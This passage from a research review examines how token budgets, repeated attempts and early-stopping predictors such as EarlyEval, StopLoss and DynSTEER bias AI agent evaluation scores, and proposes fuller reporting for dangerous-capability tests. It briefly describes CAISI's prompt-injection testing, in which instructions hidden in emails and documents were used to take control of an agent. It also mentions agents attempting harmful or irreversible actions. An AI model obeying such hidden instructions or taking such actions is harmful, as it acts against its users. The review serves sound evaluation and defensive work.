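The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more trustworthy, because its grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers. Even so, the ten attempts per question combine five with feedback, which succeeded about half the time, and five without, which succeeded about a third of the time, so their pass@10 doesn't measure performance under either condition. On FrontierMath, 65.3% corresponds to solving 47 of 72 combinations of six models and 12 tasks. Solving two fewer would have erased the advantage of the short attempts.

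### How EarlyEval predicts an outcome

A preset limit treats a promising attempt and a hopeless one alike. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, instead predict each attempt's outcome while it is still running. They want to make repeated testing affordable during development, and cite costs of $715 to $935 for running three frontier models once each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The method works as follows:

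1. Collect completed attempts by other agents on the same benchmark, with their results.
2. Train one classifier to recognise attempts that will succeed and another to recognise attempts that will fail.
3. After every step of a new attempt, calculate both probabilities from the record so far.
4. Stop the attempt when either probability reaches a threshold, and record the predicted result as its score.

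The classifiers are collections of decision trees, which take less than a millisecond per step. They use the text of the task and the attempt, and counts of actions such as edits, searches, repeated commands and failed tests. For example, an agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error is likely to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers also compare the agent's work with the known correct fix.

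The researchers tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 recorded attempts, always leaving the tested agent out of the training data. On Terminal-Bench, they also ran separate tests that excluded either the agent's model or its scaffold from the training data. The shift in the last column is the average size of the change in an agent's success rate, whether up or down.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Average shift |
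|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 0.90 | 25% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23% | 0.9 points |

With a new scaffold on Terminal-Bench, using only the failure classifier reduces the saving to 13%. The agents' ranking stayed almost the same on every benchmark. However, Shi and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing these results, taking the lowest that kept the average shift within about two points. The small shifts are therefore partly due to that choice, and an evaluator with a new benchmark can't choose a threshold this way. At a threshold of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified, the method saves 63% of steps but shifts success rates by 4.1 points.

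The researchers recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development but advise against using it for published scores. The details of the shifts support this advice.

### What a small average shift hides

Wrong predictions of success and failure partly cancel out in the average success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval wrongly recorded about 1.2% of all attempts as successes and 0.5% as failures. It got about 1.7% of attempts wrong in total, but the average success rate rose by only 0.8 points.

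The success classifier rarely or never reached its threshold on Toolathlon or on Terminal-Bench with a new model, so most errors lowered the score. On Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, EarlyEval wrongly recorded about 1.9% of attempts as successes and 0.9% as failures, so most errors raised the score. Using only the failure classifier lowered agents' scores by an average of 2.0 points on Terminal-Bench with a new model and 0.9 points on Toolathlon. The top three agents' scores fell more, by an average of 3.1 and 1.8 points respectively, and one of them fell by 4.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three agents' scores all fell slightly, although the average across all 16 agents rose.

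One reason is that a strong agent has more successes to lose. It may also solve tasks that the agents in the training data failed, so its partial record can resemble their failures. These results can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the errors make the strongest agents look closer in ability to the rest. This matters because dangerous-capability evaluations usually test a strong new model.

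As with optstop, a small absolute shift can be large relative to a low success rate. At a 5% success rate, losing 0.9 percentage points removes almost a fifth of all successes.

Stopping attempts that are predicted to fail can hide rare successes even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 98% of the attempts it rates 98% likely to fail do fail. On a task with a success rate of *p* = 0.02, such a predictor would start at a failure probability of 0.98 if it could recognise the task. With a threshold of 0.95, it would stop every attempt before the first step, so the evaluator would never see a success, even though 2% of the attempts would have succeeded.

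On the eight tasks from earlier, this rule would immediately stop every attempt at the four hardest. If it made no errors on the other four, the average success rate would fall by only one point, from 22.3% to 21.3%. But with thirty attempts per task, the model would solve 3.96 tasks on average instead of 5.46, and the apparent pass@30 would drop from 68% to 49%. A shift in average success as small as EarlyEval's can therefore accompany a large drop in measured rare capabilities.

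EarlyEval trains on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it can recognise those tasks to some extent. Removing the task description from its data lowered its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified only from 95.0% to 94.5%, so it doesn't depend heavily on the description. Other clues, such as file names and error messages, can still reveal the task. The paper gives the number of wrong failure predictions but not the tasks on which they occurred, so we don't know whether they fall mainly on unusual successes. One could check this in the stored attempts by counting, for each success that EarlyEval would have stopped, how many other agents solved the same task.

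### StopLoss and a threshold that didn't transfer

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a failure predictor to save money when agents do real work. At step 5 and every third step after that, small language models read the agent's last three actions and their results. StopLoss stops the attempt if the models' average failure score reaches a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that StopLoss would stop at most 5% of the successful attempts in a separate set.

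They tested StopLoss on software tasks by replaying complete attempts, so they knew how each stopped attempt would have ended. The last two columns can be calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark and model | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | True success rate | Rate if stopped attempts count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | 72% | 71% |
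| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | 77% | 77% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | 68% | 49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | 50% | 46% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-Bench Pro, more than half of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. StopLoss removed 28% of the successes, although the target was at most 5%. If an evaluator had used it for scoring, Luna's lead over Sonnet on that benchmark would have shrunk from 17 points to three.

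The predictor was about as good at telling failures from successes on SWE-Bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified, where it stopped only 1% of Luna's successes. But a larger share of successful attempts reached the threshold on SWE-Bench Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the attempts were longer. Luna's successful attempts had a median of 16 steps on SWE-Bench Pro and 13 on SWE-bench Verified, and each additional check is another chance to reach the threshold. If so, this kind of rule is most likely to stop successful attempts that take a long time, much like a low token limit.

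Luna's threshold came from a third set of software tasks, while Sonnet's came partly from SWE-Bench Pro itself. Sonnet lost 8% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, which is closer to the target than Luna's loss, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the threshold alone.

StopLoss lowered Luna's cost per solved task on SWE-Bench Pro by 24%, even with 40 lost successes. That may suit a company that can give the unsolved tasks to someone else, but those lost successes are the results that matter most to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do.

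### DynSTEER and unexpected routes to a solution

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, use a plan of the task instead of learning from past attempts. Before an attempt begins, a language model drafts several plans, and the steps that appear in most of them become milestones. Automatic checks and language models then rate the agent's work as it goes from one milestone to the next. DynSTEER stops an attempt for any of three reasons:

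- The agent tries something harmful or irreversible.
- The rating for a stage is too low.
- The agent makes 16 observations without reaching a new milestone.

The first rule can record a genuine failure if the task forbids the action. But the list of harmful actions also comes from a language model, and about 8% of the actions on it were missing from a list written by human experts. The third rule penalises a solution that isn't in the plans, because an agent on an unexpected route may pass no milestones until it finishes. On SWE-Bench Pro, this rule caused two thirds of the stops.

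In tests with four models, DynSTEER saved 18% of steps on 509 tool-use scenarios and 8% on 39 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Its scores are ratings of the quality of the agent's work, so its effect on them isn't comparable with EarlyEval's effect on success rates. Compared with ratings of complete attempts, its ratings reversed the order of one of the six pairs of models on the tool-use scenarios and two of the six on SWE-Bench Pro.

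DynSTEER also produced larger differences between the models' scores, which the paper presents as an improvement. In a test on 100 scenarios, switching off early stopping reduced the paper's measure of these differences from 0.053 to 0.029. Larger differences are useful only if they are correct, and the differences will also grow if the rules stop one model more often because it works in an unusual way.

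### Letting some of the stopped attempts finish

An evaluator can measure the bias from a failure predictor in the same way as the bias from dropping tasks, by letting each attempt that the predictor flags finish with probability *q* and weighting its result by 1/*q*. The average success rate is then unbiased, however poor the predictor is. For pass@k, the evaluator makes one random draw per task to decide whether all of the task's flagged attempts continue or none do, and applies the weight to the estimate for the whole task.

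With *q* = 0.25, StopLoss would have let about 18 of Luna's 70 flagged attempts on SWE-Bench Pro finish, and about ten of these would have succeeded. This would have exposed the bad threshold after only a few attempts, but it would also have reduced the savings by a quarter.

The method is less effective at finding a rare success on a particular task. If the predictor flags all thirty attempts at a task with *p* = 0.02, and each continues with probability 0.25, the evaluator sees a success only 14% of the time, compared with 45% if every attempt finishes. Over a large benchmark, the continued attempts can show that the predictor flags some attempts that would have succeeded, but they will usually miss the rare successes on any single task.

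## What a budget-limited evaluation should report

A reader can correct for many of the biases described so far, but only if the evaluator explains how they spent the budget.

### The quantity and the budget

The evaluator should name the quantity they estimated, including *k*. A company that mistook the eight tasks' pass@30 for their pass@1 would expect first tries to work three times as often as they do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends choosing the numbers of attempts in advance and warns against comparing results for different numbers as if they were the same measure. It also recommends stating whether the attempts depend on one another.

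An evaluation should report its budget in attempts, tokens and money, because none of these determines the others. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) compared two methods under the same cap of four times the tokens allowed for a single answer. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote three programs and picked one. In the other, it criticised its first program and revised it if necessary. The first method cost 7.7 cents per task and the second 1.7 cents, a difference that readers could not infer from the cap alone.

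A misreported limit can also mislead readers. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Until then, readers had reason to think the model needed no more than a million tokens for that result.

An evaluation should define what it counts as an attempt. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found seventeen different units of attempt in use. It also found that 90 of 102 evaluations didn't state whether the agent had information about its budget, although that information may change how the agent works.

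### The rules for spending the budget

How many failures or successes an evaluator finds depends on how they divide attempts among tasks. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded attempts by a customer service agent at 70 airline tasks, and weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by its likely consequences. With 50 attempts, equal sampling found failures with a total weight of 62 on average, while a rule that favoured tasks likely to produce serious failures found 215. A reader who didn't know the allocation rules could think these totals came from two different agents, one more than three times as dangerous as the other.

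The evaluator should also state whether they fixed the rules before seeing any results, because the final record doesn't show whether they stopped when the score looked good. *ParEvalLayer* (2026), which examines when a partly finished evaluation can support a decision, lists what a live benchmark needs for early stopping. The list includes a task order and stopping rules set in advance, complete records of the resources used, and explicit policies for retries and grader failures.

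The retry policy can change a score considerably. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a software fault caused every failure and retries each failed attempt once. The average success rate on the eight tasks would rise from 22% to 32%, and the evaluator would be reporting pass@2 as pass@1.

### Results for every task

If the evaluator publishes the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate pass@k themselves and see which tasks the model never solved, neither of which they can do from an average alone. One precedent is the evaluation of an upgraded Claude Sonnet model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which reports per-task results after the average success rates.

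The table has to include dropped tasks and skipped tests. Yang and colleagues stopped testing two models on command-line tasks after each failed all 30 tasks, with one attempt per task. They disclosed this and left the remaining entries blank instead of entering zeros. The distinction matters because 30 failures are compatible with an average success rate of almost 10%.

An evaluation should report attempts cut off by the budget in their own column, separate from failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* counts 79 evaluations that grouped running out of budget with failure. A reader of such an evaluation could conclude that the model can't do a task when it only needed more tokens.

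Leaving unfinished attempts out of the score can overstate how often an agent succeeds. Suppose agent A finishes 40 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 30, while agent B finishes all 100 and succeeds in 50. Agent A scores 75% to agent B's 50% on finished attempts, but 30% to 50% on all attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates most of its results from completed runs only, but also gives the completion rate over all 2,160 runs. It recommends that other evaluations publish completion rates and confidence intervals too.

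How the evaluator scores a missing answer can reverse a finding. In one of Yang and colleagues' programming tests, a model had to choose among its own three programs. The original rule gave no credit when the model didn't return a usable choice, and under that rule this method scored 8.6 points below a single answer. When the researchers instead submitted the first available program in those cases, the method scored 3.6 points above.

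For each task the model never solved, the evaluator should give the upper limit on *p* next to the number of failures, because a bare zero suggests that the model can't do the task.

### How the evaluator chose the configuration

If the evaluator searched for the best prompt or scaffold, they should state how many candidates they tried, how they ranked them, how much of the budget the search used, and whether the final score comes from fresh attempts. Otherwise, readers may credit the chosen prompt or scaffold for a high score that was due to luck. The ranking measure also affects which candidate is chosen, since the prompt with the best pass@1 may not have the best pass@30.

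CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, avoided the winner's curse in the success rates it published in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendars and documents could take control of an agent. CAISI used one set of scenarios to pick the best of 31 public attacks for each model, document type and malicious task, and a separate set to measure how often the chosen attack worked.

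### The recommendations of June 2026

After showing how much scores depend on token limits, McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Report performance over a range of computing budgets.** A curve shows whether the score was still rising at the limit and is therefore only a lower bound. Where possible, evaluators should also distinguish between solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens.
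- **Document the protocol and justify it.** The protocol includes the number of submissions, the feedback after each one, and the division of tokens between one long attempt and several short ones. The choices should fit the situation that the evaluation represents. Telling a model whether its answer is correct is realistic for code that anyone can run, but less so for open-ended expert questions.
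- **Compare models at matched budgets over a wide range.** A comparison at one low limit can hide the progress of newer models.

Matched budgets are hard to achieve. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on tools for agents, notes that an exact claim of equal budgets requires a common cap set in advance and an allocation rule for each side. Even when two models use the same number of tokens, they can cost different amounts. At the prices Yang and colleagues list, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 13 times as much per input token as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 17 times as much per output token.

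McFadyen and colleagues made the same number of attempts at every task, so their recommendations don't cover rules that depend on earlier results. The items on allocation and stopping rules, dropped tasks, upper limits after zero successes, and retesting the winner therefore go beyond those recommendations. Counting cut-off attempts separately is closer to what they did, since they report how attempts ended on each benchmark. Without feedback, 34.5% of attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, compared with 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam.

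The closest existing standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on how to report chemical and biological evaluations. Its checklist includes the number of runs, measures of uncertainty, elicitation methods, and the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. It also covers what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It has no separate item for stopping rules or for tasks that received fewer attempts because of their results.

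### A protocol in four steps

An evaluator can plan an evaluation so that this information is available at the end. They would write down the rules first and then follow these steps:

1. Make the same minimum number of attempts at every task. These attempts give an unbiased estimate of pass@1, whatever happens later.
2. Spend most of the remaining budget adaptively. To find out what the model can do at all, take turns among the unsolved tasks and stop working on each one at its first success.
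3. Pick some of the still unsolved tasks at random and give them a fixed number of further attempts.
4. State what the evaluation could have missed.

With 240 attempts for the eight tasks, the evaluator might use 80 in the first step, 120 in the second, and the remaining 40 on one randomly chosen task in the third. The model would solve about six tasks on average, compared with 5.46 under equal sampling, but the standard deviation of the pass@1 estimate would rise from 2.0 to 3.5 points.

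### A model report for the eight tasks

All figures in this example report are illustrative. The evaluator doesn't know the true values of *p*, so the tasks are labeled by letter instead, from A (the easiest) to H (the impossible one).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main quantity | pass@30, with up to 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Budget used | 240 attempts, 288 million tokens, $576 |
| Rules, fixed in advance | 10 attempts at every task, 120 in turn among unsolved tasks until their first success, 40 at one unsolved task drawn at random |
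| Configuration | Best of three prompts by pass@10 on other tasks, at a further cost of 60 attempts and $144 |
| pass@1 | 21%, with a standard error of 3.5 points |
| pass@30 | 63%, with a standard error of at most 18 points |

| Task | First 10 attempts | Adaptive attempts | Random check | Failures at the token limit | Upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 successes | – | – | 0 | – |
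| B | 5 successes | – | – | 1 | – |
| C | 3 successes | – | – | 1 | – |
| D | 1 success | – | – | 2 | – |
| E | 0 | 1 success in 13 | – | 4 | – |
| F | 0 | 0 in 36 | 1 success in 40 | 11 | – |
| G | 0 | 0 in 36 | – | 21 | 6.3% |
| H | 0 | 0 in 35 | – | 1 | 6.4% |

The pass@1 estimate uses only the first ten attempts at each task. A reader who doesn't know the allocation rule might instead divide all 19 successes by all 240 attempts and get 8%, far below the true 22%. The evaluator can estimate pass@30 even though four tasks received only ten attempts, because those four had already succeeded. Task E first succeeded on attempt 23, and the other three had no success in their first thirty, so five of the eight tasks were solved within thirty attempts. The rules guarantee that the evaluator can tell whether each task was solved within thirty attempts, as long as no more than six tasks fail all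 of their first ten.

The report could end with this statement of what the evaluation might have missed:

Tasks G and H are unresolved. The chance of at least one success in thirty attempts at either task could still be as high as 86%. Almost half of the failed attempts at task G reached the token limit, so longer attempts might succeed. The model failed task F 46 times before the random check produced a success, so a similar number of failures on G and H is weak evidence that the model can't do them.

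If the evaluator weighted the random check as described earlier, the success on task F would count for all three tasks unsolved at that point, but one draw is too few to support such an estimate. On a benchmark with hundreds of unsolved tasks, the evaluator could check dozens of them and estimate how many more the model would solve.

### What two published reports disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 clearly reports which of the two models was used in each evaluation. They share the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards. The card also labels one result inconclusive. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version trained without safeguards scored in the range linked to one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic considered the test too easy to be informative, and its targets were simulated rather than human.

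Matched budgets are only partly covered. Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so the figures reflect whatever attempts and token limits those developers used. According to the executive summary, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the reported cyber evaluations, but the summary gives no attempt counts or token limits for this comparison. A reader of the summary alone can't tell whether the lead would grow or shrink with a larger budget.

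In July 2026, UK AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The caption of its main chart gives the number of tasks, the number of attempts per task (five) and the token limit per attempt (2.5 million). But the chart's measure, an average success rate "given 5 attempts per task", could be either pass@1 or pass@5. The chart also shows averages, so readers can't tell from it how many tasks a model never solved.

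The token limit is low for these tasks, since the models in the June study were still improving on similar tasks at 50 million tokens. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. If those closed models gain more from longer attempts than GLM-5.2 does, the real gap is more than four months.

UK AISI gave more of this context in an April report on Claude Mythos Preview. It stated that the averages for two older models came from ten runs of at most 10 million tokens each, and that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit and would probably do better with more.

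### Objections to fuller reporting

Most items on the list cost little because evaluation software already records attempts, successes and tokens. The random check, the fresh attempts for the winner and the longer token limits cost more. In a post on choosing budgets, UK AISI warns that a high limit can waste money on tokens that produce nothing.

The same post describes cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In the model report, an attempt costs $2.40 on average, so the one success on task F cost about $206. That figure is more useful to a safety team than a success rate of 1%, because many attackers could afford $206. An unsolved task has no cost per success, but the upper limit on *p* gives a minimum expected cost, which is $38 for task G.

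A stronger objection is that detailed results could help someone misuse a model. For example, a table of biological tasks could show which steps of making a weapon the model can already assist with. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party. An evaluator can also publish the counts under neutral labels, as in the model report, so that readers can calculate pass@k and see how many tasks are unresolved without learning what the tasks are. Neutral labels hide less if the benchmark is small and its tasks are publicly known.

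Many readers also want a single number to compare models. That is reasonable if every model has the same *k*, token limit and allocation rule, and if the number always appears with them. Even a headline can include *k* and the token limit, as in "63% pass@30 at 2 million tokens".

One standard budget won't suit every benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed completed evaluations to find what share of the tasks is needed to reach the same conclusions about pairs of agents as the full benchmark. The share was 15% for AppWorld and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. Even 95% wasn't enough for SWE-bench Lite. The paper recommends reporting how many comparisons remain unresolved, and drawing no conclusion from a partial evaluation that misses its targets for accuracy and coverage.

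### When an unsolved task is unresolved

Failures can't prove that a model is unable to do a task, so a safety decision requires specifying in advance how many attempts a plausible misuser could make and what chance of success would be acceptable. If the model hasn't solved a task, the question of whether it can stays open until the upper limit on the misuser's chance of success in that many attempts falls below the acceptable level.

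This standard is hard to meet. Suppose a misuser could make thirty attempts and the developer would accept a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. Ruling out a higher chance with 95% confidence takes about 850 attempts, all of them failures. Tasks G and H fall far short, with 46 and 45 failures.

Evaluators shouldn't conclude from a long run of failures that a model lacks a capability if many attempts reached the token limit, if the success rate was still rising at that limit, or if the model solved similar tasks in the random check. The same applies if the model failed at something other than the capability in question. In April 2026, Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was weak at attacking industrial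 systems.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer who had treated the April failure as lasting evidence of safety would have been wrong within weeks, even though the model's name hadn't changed. The May result doesn't prove that the earlier version could have completed Cooling Tower.

If success at an unresolved task would cross a safety threshold, the developer can pay for more attempts or apply the stronger safeguards as if the model had succeeded. Reaching 850 failures on task G would take about 800 more attempts. At $2.40 each, they would cost roughly $1,900, a small expense for a company deciding whether to release a model. At $300 each, they would cost about $240,000, and applying the safeguards may be the better choice.
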